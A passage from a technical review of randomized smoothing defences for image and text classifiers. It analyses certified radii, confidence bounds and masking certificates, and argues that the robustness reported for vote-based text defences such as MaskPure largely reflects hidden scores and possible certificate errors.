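$$\nabla \bar p(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla p_i(c).$$

A vote share gives an attacker no useful gradient. With the random alterations held fixed, a tiny change to the image almost never changes a copy's label, so the gradient of the vote count is zero nearly everywhere. At the few points where a label changes, the count jumps and has no gradient. The same is true of one-hot voting.

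*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes a thought experiment about a single classifier with two output modes. In the first mode, it reports probabilities, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat, and a small change to the image shifts them slightly. In the second, it reports only "airplane", and the same change does not alter the output. But the classifier still labels as a cat every image that it labelled as a cat in the first mode. The attacker has fewer clues about which changes to try, but can often train a similar model that has gradients and attack that one instead.

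Votes can stop an attack that mechanically differentiates the final output. But a white-box attacker has the model, so they can compute the base classifier's scores on each copy, average them and follow the gradient of that average instead. An image that fools the average may not fool the vote, so the attacker still has to check it.

The gradient is missing only because the number of copies is finite. If the vote covered every possible noisy copy of an image, moving the image slightly would shift all the copies with it, and a slightly different fraction would land in each class. Under Gaussian noise, the vote share would therefore change smoothly, even if the base classifier output only labels. Moon and colleagues include a proof that the share's slope is never steeper than $\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$, or about $0.8/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the noise. An attacker who moves the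 image a distance $\epsilon$ (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) can therefore lower a class's share of this full vote by at most about $0.8\,\epsilon/\sigma$.

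## What a count of votes can certify

Because the full vote share changes only gradually as an image changes, a defence can prove that small changes won't alter its answer. Suppose there are two classes, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the right class would get 93.3% of the votes over all possible noisy copies. An attacker must lower that share by 43.3 percentage points to reach a tie. The share's slope is at most $0.8/\sigma$, so the attacker must move the image a distance of at least 0.27. Cohen and colleagues proved a sharper limit, which raises the guaranteed distance for the same share to 0.75.

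### The radius under Gaussian noise

Their proof uses the worst case. Suppose we know only that the base classifier returns class A on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. Many classifiers fit that description, and some would lose more votes than others when the attacker moves the image by $\delta$. The move shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, which makes some noisy pictures less likely and others more likely. The factor by which a picture's likelihood changes depends only on its position along the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier returns A for exactly the pictures where this factor is smallest, so its boundary is a plane at right angles to $\delta$.

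Along that direction the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. For A to get the share $p_A$, the plane must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of the image, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. Once the attacker has moved the image a distance $\|\delta\|$ towards the plane, A's share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

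With two classes, A keeps its majority as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With more classes, the share of the strongest rival, B, can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Setting the two shares equal gives the certified radius:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Changing the image by less than $R$ cannot change the label that the smoothed classifier $g$ gives it. The proof requires no assumptions about the base classifier, so it holds for a network of any size. No formula that uses only the two shares can guarantee a larger radius, because the flat-plane classifier's label changes just beyond $R$.

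These radii are small. A distance of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using $\sigma=0.25$, and for 12% at a radius of 3.0, using $\sigma=1.0$. Researchers call these percentages certified accuracy.

### How many copies a certificate needs

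The defence can only estimate $p_A$ from the votes of $n$ copies, so it computes a lower bound, usually the Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the share at which A would receive at least as many votes as observed with probability $\alpha$; at any lower share, that probability would be smaller. The bound exceeds $p_A$ with probability at most $\alpha$, which is often set at 0.001. Cohen and colleagues choose the leading class with a small first batch of copies and count its votes on a fresh batch, because its lead in the first batch may be partly due to chance.

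When all $n$ votes agree, the lower bound on the winning class's true share is $\alpha^{1/n}$, because a class with true share $p$ wins every vote with probability $p^n$. For 11 copies and $\alpha=0.001$, the bound is 0.534. The usual procedure takes this bound as $p_A$ and assigns the remaining share to a single rival, so $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, or about 0.04 when $\sigma=0.5$. One dissenting vote among the 11 lowers the bound to 0.41, and no certificate is possible. With 100 unanimous copies, the bound is 0.933 and the radius about 0.75, and one dissenting vote lowers the radius only to 0.67.

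Certifying a large radius takes many copies even when the base classifier never errs. At this noise level, a radius of 1.0 takes at least 301 unanimous copies and a radius of 2.0 about 218,000.

The shortcut of giving all the remaining votes to one rival is safe, but it can make the certified radius much smaller. If A has 60% of the votes and its strongest rival has 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the shortcut gives 0.13. If A leads by 45% to 20%, the full formula gives 0.18 and the shortcut certifies no radius. The full formula also needs a bound on the rival's share, and the usual method splits $\alpha$ between the two bounds. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) instead bounds the difference between the two classes directly. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy only from 66.2% to 67.0% at a radius of 2.0, but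 from zero to 53.8% at radii from 3.0 to 4.5. The advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows.

### Certificates for averaged scores

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same argument also gives a certificate when a class's vote share is replaced by its average score, such as an average probability, provided the scores lie in a fixed range. The worst case is again a plane with a score of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Averaging scores is often called soft smoothing, and counting votes hard smoothing.

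The two certificates apply to different classifiers, since voting and averaging scores can produce different labels for the same image. A proof about the vote therefore does not cover a system that averages scores. Zeng and colleagues computed RanMASK's certificates from vote counts, so those certificates do not apply to the version of RanMASK that averages scores.

Soft smoothing also needs a different confidence bound, because Clopper-Pearson works only for yes-or-no outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality works for any scores between 0 and 1. It subtracts a fixed allowance from the observed mean:

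$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With 100 copies and $\alpha=0.001$ the allowance is 0.186. Even an observed mean of 1.0 then gives a bound of only 0.814 and a radius of about 0.45, against 0.75 for 100 unanimous votes. The allowance is the same however little the scores vary. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use the empirical Bernstein inequality instead, whose allowance depends on the observed variance $S$:

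$$\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The table gives the largest radius each method can certify at $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$ when the right class scores 1 on every copy.

| Copies | Votes, Clopper-Pearson | Averages, Hoeffding | Averages, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.04 | none | none |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 1.04 | 1.46 |
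| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 | 1.79 |

With 100 copies, the second term of the Bernstein allowance alone is 0.179, so knowing that the variance is zero hardly helps. With thousands of copies, the method closes most of the gap.

Votes also certify a larger radius than averaged scores when the classifier is consistent but unsure. If it gives the right class a probability of 0.55 on every copy, the vote is unanimous, and 100,000 copies certify a radius of 1.91. The average score is only 0.55, which gives a radius of about 0.06. Kumar and colleagues regard the larger radius as misleading, because a vote cast with 51% confidence counts as much as one cast with 99%. A certificate for the vote shows only that the label is stable, however confident the classifier is in it.

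They also recover much of the radius for averages by using the whole distribution of scores. For any threshold $s$, the share of copies scoring above $s$ behaves like a vote share, so the Gaussian argument limits how fast it can fall. Adding up these limits over many thresholds gives a lower bound on the average after an attack. In the example, nearly all the copies demonstrably score at least 0.55, and the radius rises from 0.06 to about 0.58.

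Delattre and colleagues choose between hard and soft rules separately for each image. They use a first batch of copies to find the conversion from logits to scores that seems likely to give the largest radius, then certify with a fresh batch. The options include softmax at various temperatures and the rounding that turns scores into votes. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points over a strong existing system that counts votes. However, the certificate covers only the conversion chosen for the original image, and the procedure could choose a different one for a tampered image.

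### Raw logits and one-hot votes

Averages of raw logits have no such certificate. A logit has no fixed range, so no finite sample can rule out rare, extreme values that shift the true mean. For example, if one noisy copy in 10,000 has a margin of −1,000,000, the true mean margin falls by 100, yet a sample of 100 copies will include no such copy 99% of the time.

An engineer can avoid this problem by clipping the margins to a range from $a$ to $b$ and rescaling their mean $e$ to $(e-a)/(b-a)$, as Kumar and colleagues' theorem requires. A mean margin of 4 in a range from −10 to 10 becomes 0.7, and the radius at $\sigma=0.5$ is 0.26, before any allowance for sampling error. If the range runs from −20 to 20, the same mean becomes 0.6 and the radius falls to 0.13. A narrower range gives a larger radius for the same mean, but it discards more of the information that averaging logits was meant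 to keep. The certificate also applies only to the classifier with clipped margins.

One-hot voting does not change the certificate. The proof concerns which class wins the vote, and the same class wins whether the system reports that class's vote share or a 1. A stronger guarantee therefore cannot explain why Gietz and Kalita measure higher robust accuracy with one-hot votes than with vote shares.

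### Certificates for changed words

For text, the natural measure of an attack is the number of changed words. Let a text $x$ have $h$ words, of which each copy keeps $k$ and masks the rest, and let $p(x)$ be the share of all possible copies that get the right label. If an attacker changes $d$ words to produce $x'$, Zeng and colleagues prove that

$$p(x)-p(x')\le\beta\Delta,\qquad \Delta=1-\binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}.$$

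$\Delta$ is the probability that a copy shows at least one changed word. In all other copies the mask hides every change, so the base classifier receives the same masked text as before and gives the same label. The right label can therefore lose votes only from copies that show a change and were labelled correctly before it. $\beta$ is the share of the copies showing a changed position that get the right label on the original text. The vote is safe if $p(x)-\beta\Delta>0.5$.

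When a news item of 44 words is masked at 90%, each copy keeps four words. If an attacker changes five words, $\Delta$ is 0.394. If $\beta$ equals $p(x)$, the condition becomes $p(x)(1-\Delta)>0.5$, which requires the base classifier to get at least 82.6% of the copies right. Six changed words require 92%. Seven cannot be certified even with a perfect classifier, because more than half of the copies then contain a changed word. Under Gaussian noise, more copies always allow a larger radius if the votes stay unanimous, but under masking, the masking rate limits how many changed words can be certified, however many copies are used.

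The theorem is stricter than the intuition behind the defence because it treats every copy that shows even one changed word as lost, not only the copies that show most of the changed words.

Gietz and Kalita extend the theorem to MaskPure, which refills the gaps before classifying. They assume that the language model always fills a given masked text in the same way. Two texts that are identical after masking are therefore still identical after refilling, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Random refilling would also work, as long as the choice of words depends only on the masked text.

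### The problem with β

$\beta$ depends on which words the attacker changes, which the defender doesn't know in advance. Zeng and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by drawing 200 random sets of positions and 10,000 random masks for each. They kept the masks that left at least one of the positions visible, measured how often the classifier was right, and averaged over the sets. The result was almost identical to $p(x)$ on both datasets, so they used $p(x)$ in place of $\beta$. Gietz and Kalita did the same.

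This agreement was inevitable. A copy with $k$ visible words shows at least one of $d$ random positions with probability $\Delta$, whether or not its label is right, so $\beta$ averaged over random positions equals $p(x)$ for every text and every classifier. The experiment gives no information about the positions an attacker would choose.

An attacker would choose the words that matter most. Suppose a ten-word review contains one telling word, "love", and each copy keeps three words. The classifier is right on all the copies that show "love" (30% of the total) and on 65% of the others, so $p(x)=0.755$. Using $p(x)$ for $\beta$ gives $0.755-0.755\times0.3=0.529$, which certifies the review against any one-word change. But if the attacker replaces "love" with a word that misleads every copy showing it, the right class keeps only 45.5% of the votes and loses. The true $\beta$ for that word is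 1. A defender who sets $\beta$ to 1 throughout gets a smaller but valid certificate.

### Certificates that the theorem does not allow

A second problem with the published certificates is that no text can meet their condition unless the defence masks more than half of the words. For one changed word, $\Delta$ is $k/h$, or about $1-m$ at masking rate $m$. With $\beta$ equal to $p(x)$, the condition is then roughly $p(x)\,m>0.5$, and $p(x)$ is at most 1. A better estimate of $\beta$ would not help, because $\beta$ averages $p(x)$ over the positions. If the condition held for every position an attacker might choose, it would also hold with $\beta$ equal to $p(x)$.

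Yet Zeng and colleagues report a median certificate of one word at 40% masking on news items, and at rates as low as 20% on film reviews. Gietz and Kalita report one word at only 10% masking. The table compares the reported medians for news items with the largest certificate the condition allows for a 44-word text if every copy gets the right label.

| Words masked | Most the condition allows | RanMASK, reported | MaskPure, reported |
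|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | – | 1 |
| 30% | 0 | – | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 70% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2 | 3 | – |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | – |
| 85% | 3 | 4 | – |
| 90% | 6 | 5 | – |

Up to 85% masking, every reported median is exactly one word too high. (Much longer texts could reach the reported values at 80% and 85%, but only with nearly unanimous votes.)

The procedure that Zeng and colleagues print explains the pattern. It starts with zero changed words, adds one for as long as the condition holds, and then returns the first number that failed rather than the last that passed. A text whose right label merely has a majority passes at zero, fails at one, and receives a certificate of one word. Gietz and Kalita say they followed a similar process, so they probably made the same mistake. This explanation is an inference, since either group's code may differ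 from the printed procedure, but it accounts for all the impossible entries. If the error runs through the whole table, RanMASK's best median is four words rather than five on news items, and one rather than two on film reviews.

The correction matters most for MaskPure. Gietz and Kalita say that it matches at 10% masking what RanMASK achieves at 40%, and they count this in its favour because light masking has less of a downside. If both certificates are really zero, the comparison does not show an advantage for MaskPure. They also ran their attack tests at 30% masking, where the theorem cannot protect a text against even one changed word, so any robustness MaskPure shows in those tests is uncertified.

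### Combining averages with votes

A system can still have a certificate for votes if it averages scores inside the base classifier, as Horváth and colleagues do with the logits of several models. The whole group of models then counts as one base classifier. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, so the logits need no clipping.

Averaging models also helps by making predictions steadier, which raises the true share $p_A$. Extra copies only bring the lower bound closer to $p_A$. In a calculation fitted to one CIFAR-10 image, Horváth and colleagues found that going from one model to 50 raised the expected radius by 191%. Giving a single model 50 times as many copies, which takes about the same amount of computation, raised it by 28%. In their main tests at $\sigma=0.5$, ensembles of ten networks certified 29.8% of images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 22.0% for single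 networks trained in the same way.

Testing in stages can reduce the computation. If a defender wants to certify one particular radius, 100 copies are often enough, and the procedure uses 1,000, then 10,000 and finally 120,000 only if the result is still unclear. Each stage is another chance to be wrong, so the method divides $\alpha$ by the number of stages. Testing this way cut the number of copies by a factor of up to 55.

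Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, use a run-off to certify predictions that ordinary voting cannot. They divide the input's features, such as the pixels of an image, among several models with no overlap, so changing one feature alters at most one vote. Suppose nine models cast four votes for class A, three for B and two for C. Ordinary voting cannot certify A against a change to one feature, because one altered vote can put B ahead by four to three. In a run-off between A and B, each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If C's two supporters prefer A, A wins by six to three, and would still win by five to four after one altered vote. If B's supporters also prefer A to C, and ties go to the earlier letter, an attacker cannot defeat A by using that one vote to change which classes reach the run-off.

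This certificate holds with certainty, rather than with probability $1-\alpha$, because the division of features is fixed and involves no sampling. Hammoudeh and Lowd used this approach to certify a median of 13 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 for the best method based on random masking. The same proof does not work for randomly altered copies, because one changed word or pixel can appear in many of them.

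No rule for combining models has proved best in every case. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, trained groups of five networks and compared two ways of merging their probabilities before the vote over noisy copies. One takes the geometric median, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to those of the five networks, so one extreme network has little effect. The other takes an average that gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy. They conclude that the geometric median is better at small radii, where the networks are confident, and the weighted average is better at large radii.

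Their results for CIFAR-10 suggest instead that the best rule depends on how the networks were trained, rather than on the radius. At every radius, the geometric median did at least as well as the weighted average when all five networks had trained with the same amount of noise, and no better when each had trained with a different amount. At $\sigma=0.25$ and a radius of 0.5, for example, the geometric median scored 51% against the weighted average's 47% in the first case, and 45% against 49% in the second. Some of their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, do show the switch they describe.

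### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that returns the same class with a share of 0.75 for every input. At $\sigma=0.5$ each input gets a radius of 0.34, though the classifier is useless. A tampered image can also have a certificate if the attacker has pushed it far enough into the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security" to users who don't know these details.

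Part of this criticism depends on how much the attacker can change. If the defender knows that every attack is smaller than the certified radius, a certificate on the received image does prove that the untouched original would have had the same label. The label may still be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error. In practice, a defender can rarely justify assuming such a limit. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can change its pixel values by much more than any certified radius without changing what it shows. Zeng and colleagues' theorem applies only to texts of equal length, so it does not cover an attacker who inserts or deletes words.

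Certificates can help an attacker, who can skip searching within the certified radius because it contains no successful attack. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A system that reports vote shares reveals much the same information, since anyone who knows $\sigma$ can convert a share into an estimated radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, a share of 0.933 gives a radius of about 0.75. One-hot votes withhold that estimate but don't change the radius.

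## What experiments on text classifiers measured

Gietz and Kalita ran the same defence, MaskPure, under all three rules, so their results come closest to isolating the effect of the rule. Their base classifier was BERT, trained on AG News, a collection of short news items in four topics. MaskPure used 11 copies with 30% of the words masked and refilled. They attacked 1,000 news items with DeepWordBug and with TextFooler, which they allowed either 50 or 12 synonyms per word. They reran each attack for every rule, so the attacker always used the scores from the version under attack.

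| Robust accuracy on AG News | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, 50 synonyms | TextFooler, 12 synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.1% | 16.5% | 29.5% |
| MaskPure, averaged scores | 68.9% | 53.5% | 63.9% |
| MaskPure, vote share | 79.2% | 69.3% | 76.3% |
| MaskPure, one-hot vote | 87.8% | 84.0% | 85.8% |

MaskPure's accuracy on untampered texts stayed between 95.6% and 96.3% in all the tests, so the rules barely differed there. In the tests with 50 synonyms it was 95.6% under every rule, which left 956 correctly labelled texts for TextFooler to attack. The attack succeeded on 421 of them with averaged scores, 263 with vote shares and 116 with one-hot votes.

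### Equal decisions, unequal robust accuracy

Robust accuracy was higher with one-hot voting than with vote share, by 8.6 points against DeepWordBug, 14.7 points against TextFooler with 50 synonyms and 9.5 points against TextFooler with 12. But except in ties, the two rules choose the same label from the same votes, so any given text is equally likely to be mislabelled under both, even when each query draws new copies. An attacker who submitted the same list of texts to both systems would therefore expect the same number of successes.

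The gap must come from differences in the texts that TextFooler and DeepWordBug submitted. When the classifier returned only the winning class, the attacks had less information to guide their search and found fewer texts that fooled it. The 8.6 to 14.7 points measure how much harder the search became, while the classifier itself was as easy to fool as before. Chance cannot explain gaps this large. Even if the two runs are treated as independent samples of 1,000 texts, the smallest gap is about five standard errors and the largest about eight.

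The step from averaged scores to vote share is harder to interpret. It added 10.3, 15.8 and 12.4 points, but the two rules can give different labels for the same set of copies. Some tampered texts may fool the average but not the vote. Others were probably just harder to find, because the vote share moves in steps of one eleventh. The nearly equal clean accuracies don't show how much each effect contributed, since the rules are most likely to disagree on texts that an attacker has pushed close to the boundary between two classes. The step from vote share to one-hot votes, which leaves the decisions unchanged, accounted for 43% to 48% of the total gain from averaging to one-hot voting.

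Gietz and Kalita similarly say that the field needs better "majority-vote-resistant attacks", but they still use the one-hot figures to state how far MaskPure outperforms earlier defences.

### Longer synonym lists and longer texts

A longer synonym list lets an attacker write more altered texts, so more texts that fool the classifier should be available. Without a defence, going from 12 synonyms to 50 lowered BERT's robust accuracy on AG News by 13.0 points. MaskPure lost 10.4 points with averaged scores, 7.0 with vote shares and only 1.8 with one-hot votes, a drop small enough that it could easily be chance. A longer list is of little use to an attacker who cannot tell which synonyms help.

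The pattern did not hold for film reviews from the IMDB dataset, where one-hot voting had a robust accuracy of 82% against TextFooler with 12 synonyms but only 64% with 50. The reviews average over 200 words, much longer than the news items, so an attacker can try thousands of single-word changes. With only 11 random copies per query, some of those attempts may succeed by luck, even if the attacker gets no useful signal. A longer synonym list would give more chances for this.

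The other IMDB results point the same way as those on AG News, but much less firmly:

| Robust accuracy on IMDB | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, 12 synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.4% | 5.3% |
| MaskPure, averaged scores | 63% | 73% |
| MaskPure, vote share | 71% | 75% |
| MaskPure, one-hot vote | 78% | 82% |

Gietz and Kalita tested MaskPure on only 100 reviews because of the computing time. A robust accuracy of 75% on 100 reviews has a margin of error of about eight points. Both gaps between vote share and one-hot voting are seven points, only slightly more than one standard error if the runs are independent. If all the runs used the same 100 reviews, the standard error could be smaller, but calculating it would require the result for each review. Only the 15-point gap between averaging and one-hot voting under DeepWordBug is more than two standard errors.

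### MaskPure against earlier defences

The choice of rule also affects comparisons between defences. MaskPure builds on Text Purification, the method in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022). Both methods mask several copies of a text and refill them, but Text Purification averages the classifier's probabilities, so the fair comparison is with the version of MaskPure that also averages.

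| Robust accuracy against TextFooler | AG News, 12 synonyms | AG News, 50 synonyms | IMDB, 12 synonyms | IMDB, 50 synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Purification, averaged scores | 61.5% | 34.9% | 81.5% | 51.0% |
| MaskPure, averaged scores | 63.9% | 53.5% | 73.0% | – |
| MaskPure, one-hot vote | 85.8% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 64.0% |

With 12 synonyms on AG News, MaskPure leads by 24.3 points if it uses one-hot votes. If both defences average scores instead, it leads by 2.4 points, which is within sampling error. On IMDB, the same change turns MaskPure's half-point lead into an 8.5-point deficit, though 100 reviews are too few to make that deficit conclusive.

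On AG News with 50 synonyms, however, MaskPure still leads by 18.6 points when both defences average scores, far more than chance would produce. The attacks in the two papers also seem to have been about equally strong, since undefended BERT scored 19.4% in Li, Song and Qiu's test and 16.5% in Gietz and Kalita's. This result is the best evidence that MaskPure improved on Text Purification in some way besides changing the voting rule.

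Gietz and Kalita suggest that the improvement may come from using separate models to classify texts and to fill gaps. Text Purification trains one model to do both, and they think these two goals may compete. MaskPure also omits Text Purification's adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to increase its error. But the averaged results support their explanation in only one of the three available comparisons. Some of the 18.6 points may also come from the randomness of MaskPure's 11 copies, which can mislead a search even when the system reports averages.

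The figures that Gietz and Kalita quote for two other defences, RanMASK and SAFER, match the results that Zeng and colleagues report for SAFER and for RanMASK at 5% masking. Both defences output vote shares in those experiments, so the comparable MaskPure results are those that also use vote shares. With vote shares, MaskPure scores 79.2% against DeepWordBug, compared with 78.4% for SAFER and 77.1% for RanMASK. Against TextFooler with 50 synonyms, MaskPure scores 69.3% and RanMASK 68.6%. Nearly all of MaskPure's apparent lead over these two defences comes from reporting one-hot votes instead of vote shares.

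Gietz and Kalita give no figure for SAFER against TextFooler. Zeng and colleagues measured 78.6%, which is higher than MaskPure's vote-share result, but SAFER had an advantage in that test because it used the same synonym table as the attacker.

### Voting reverses the ranking of defences

Li, Xu and colleagues compared averaging and voting on AG News with BERT as the base classifier. Their defences used 100 copies. They limited the attacker to 50 synonyms per word, changes to at most 30% of the words, and a number of queries equal to 50 times the length of the text. Under "voting", they passed the vote shares to the attacker as if they were probabilities. The results against TextFooler were:

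| Defence | Averaged scores | Vote share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT, one copy) | 19.1% | – | – |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% | 46.8 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 21.5% | 68.6% | 47.1 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 37.9% | 47.9% | 10.0 |

With averaged scores, RanMASK at 90% masking is the strongest of the three defences, and RanMASK at 5% masking is hardly better than no defence. With vote shares, 90% masking becomes the weakest. SAFER and 5% masking gain so much from vote shares because their randomised copies of an input are nearly identical, so the vote share barely changes until the label changes.

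Voting may beat averaging because it makes better decisions or because it hides the scores, and this pattern helps to separate the two causes. Better decisions should help most under heavy masking, where the copies differ widely and the two rules have more room to disagree. But voting added 10 points there and about 47 points under light masking. Lightly masked copies are nearly alike, so the classifier gives them nearly the same scores, and the average and the vote almost always choose the same label. Most of the 47 points must therefore come from hiding the scores.

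The exact sizes of these gaps are less certain. Li, Xu and colleagues report the same voting results for SAFER and 5% masking as Zeng and colleagues, including the attack success rates. The two papers share several authors, so the figures probably come from the same runs. But undefended BERT scored 19.1% in Li, Xu and colleagues' paper and 5.6% in Zeng and colleagues', which suggests that the attacks in the first paper were weaker, presumably because of the limits set on them. If so, Li, Xu and colleagues' table compares votes under a strong attack with averages under a weaker one and understates the gaps. Zeng and colleagues' own averaged results give larger gaps of 52.5 points for SAFER and 55.4 for 5% masking. At 90% masking, their gap is only 4.6 points.

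Li, Xu and colleagues also give results for a second attack, labelled TextBugger, but these are not usable because the column seems to mix two attacks and contain a copying error. The figures for undefended BERT and for averaged scores at 90% masking match those for a different attack, BERT-Attack, in the paper's main results. The figure for averaged scores at 5% masking is identical to SAFER's.

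Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that votes are useful in a deployed system, but they recommend averaged scores to researchers who want to show that a defence works. They think it may be unfair to compare voting defences with others while there are no effective attacks on votes. Their main results therefore use averaged scores, and this changes which kind of defence ranks first. FreeLB++, an adversarial training method that makes no random copies and reports its scores openly, had a robust accuracy of 51.5% against TextFooler, higher than any of the averaged results but well below SAFER's 78.6% with votes. FreeLB++ is their own method, so they benefit from the advice, but several of them also helped to build RanMASK, which looks weaker under averaging.

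### RanMASK on four datasets

Zeng and colleagues tested both rules more widely than anyone else here. Besides AG News and IMDB, they used SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and SNLI, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another. They ran three attacks, including BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words. The table shows how many points robust accuracy changed when they replaced averaged scores with vote shares.

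| Dataset, defence and base classifier | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, SAFER, BERT | +52.5 | +34.4 | +46.5 |
| AG News, 5% masked, BERT | +55.4 | +37.4 | +53.7 |
| AG News, 90% masked, BERT | +4.6 | +8.0 | +12.2 |
| AG News, 90% masked, RoBERTa | +12.4 | +11.1 | +12.1 |
| SNLI, 15% masked, RoBERTa | +10.7 | +4.6 | +16.2 |
| SST2, 30% masked, RoBERTa | +4.0 | +1.9 | +6.4 |
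| IMDB, 30% masked, RoBERTa | −5.5 | −5.0 | +4.0 |

Voting gave higher robust accuracy in 19 of the 21 comparisons. The gains on SST2 were small even though the masking was fairly light. A likely reason is that replacing one word can often flip the sentiment of a short sentence, so the attacker doesn't need scores to guide a series of changes.

The two exceptions, both on IMDB, may be due to chance. All the paper's clean and robust accuracies on IMDB are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that the tests used 200 reviews, although the paper gives 1,000 as the usual number of test texts. With 200 reviews, a difference of 5.5 points is only about 1.4 standard errors. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that votes always obstruct an attack. A vote share can vary more between queries than an averaged score does, and a long review gives an attacker many chances to get a random draw in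 which the vote goes wrong.

The paper's main results use votes, despite its own advice. Zeng and colleagues report that RanMASK raised robust accuracy by an average of 21.06 points over undefended RoBERTa on AG News, SST2 and IMDB. On SST2, they combined votes with a method that chooses which words to mask using the probability a language model assigns to each word. Without that method, the average gain is 17.0 points with votes and 12.4 with averaged scores. On SNLI, RanMASK's average gain is about 14 points with votes and only 3.4 with averaged scores. RanMASK improves on the undefended classifier under either rule, but by much less when the attacker can see the scores.

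The choice between averaging scores and counting votes also affects which masking rate a designer would pick. Zeng and colleagues varied the rate on AG News between 5% and 90%. Robust accuracy with averaged scores generally rose with the masking rate and was highest at 90%, while with votes it fell steeply between 5% and 30% and then climbed again. Someone who relied only on votes might settle on 5%, where RanMASK scored 68.6% against TextFooler with votes but 13.2% with averaged scores.

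Zeng and colleagues call this effect misleading and recommend a masking rate of about 90% under either rule. Their discussion says that robust accuracy under voting also peaks at 90%, but in their BERT results with voting, 5% masking had a higher robust accuracy than 90% masking against all three attacks. The case for 90% therefore rests on the averaged scores and on the certificates, which the theorem cannot provide at 5% masking.

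Zeng and colleagues published this warning in a preprint in June 2021, along with the results for SAFER and for light and heavy masking. Gietz and Kalita, whose paper came out three years later, quote RanMASK's results at 5% masking with votes, the setting the warning was about. They leave out their reasons for masking 30% of the words in MaskPure, citing lack of space. If they chose this rate because it gave a high robust accuracy under voting, the same problem could have affected the design of MaskPure.

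### Voting in a defence that adds noise inside the network

The effect is not limited to defences that mask words at random. Moon and colleagues built RSMI, which adds Gaussian noise to the internal layers of the network and masks a few of the words that most influence the prediction. They averaged scores in their main tests and measured the effect of voting separately in an appendix. One of their datasets, QNLI, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The robust accuracies against TextFooler were:

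| Dataset | BERT, averaged | BERT, votes | RoBERTa, averaged | RoBERTa, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74.1% | 86.1% |
| IMDB | 56.4% | 77.2% | 73.4% | 81.9% |
| QNLI | 41.2% | 63.6% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

Voting added between 8.5 and 22.4 points and narrowed the gap between the two base classifiers. On AG News, RoBERTa was 10.9 points better than BERT with averaged scores but only 0.7 points better with votes. On IMDB the gap shrank from 17.0 points to 4.7. One would expect this if the attacks on the voting systems failed mainly for lack of a signal. The base classifier's robustness would then matter less, because TextFooler would seldom get far enough to test it.

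On AG News and QNLI, TextFooler made only 8% to 25% more queries per text when the system voted. With BERT on AG News, the average rose from 503 to 572. Moon and colleagues ran the attacks with their default settings and added no limits, so when TextFooler failed, it had probably reached the end of its list of words rather than run out of queries.

RSMI's voting procedure returns only the winning class, so this experiment is closer to a comparison of averaging with one-hot voting than with vote share. It cannot separate the effect of hiding scores from the effect of choosing different labels. RSMI normally makes five predictions first, and makes 50 more only if the first five do not agree clearly enough. Moon and colleagues replaced voting with averaging only in the second stage, so the averaged version may also contain obstacles.

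This two-stage procedure itself raised RoBERTa's robust accuracy against TextFooler to 74.1%, from 64% for a version that used five samples in a single stage. Moon and colleagues say that the random masking and noise make it harder for an attack to find which way to change the text. Some of the robustness that remains under averaging may therefore also come from giving the attack an unreliable signal.

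### When the winning text no longer works

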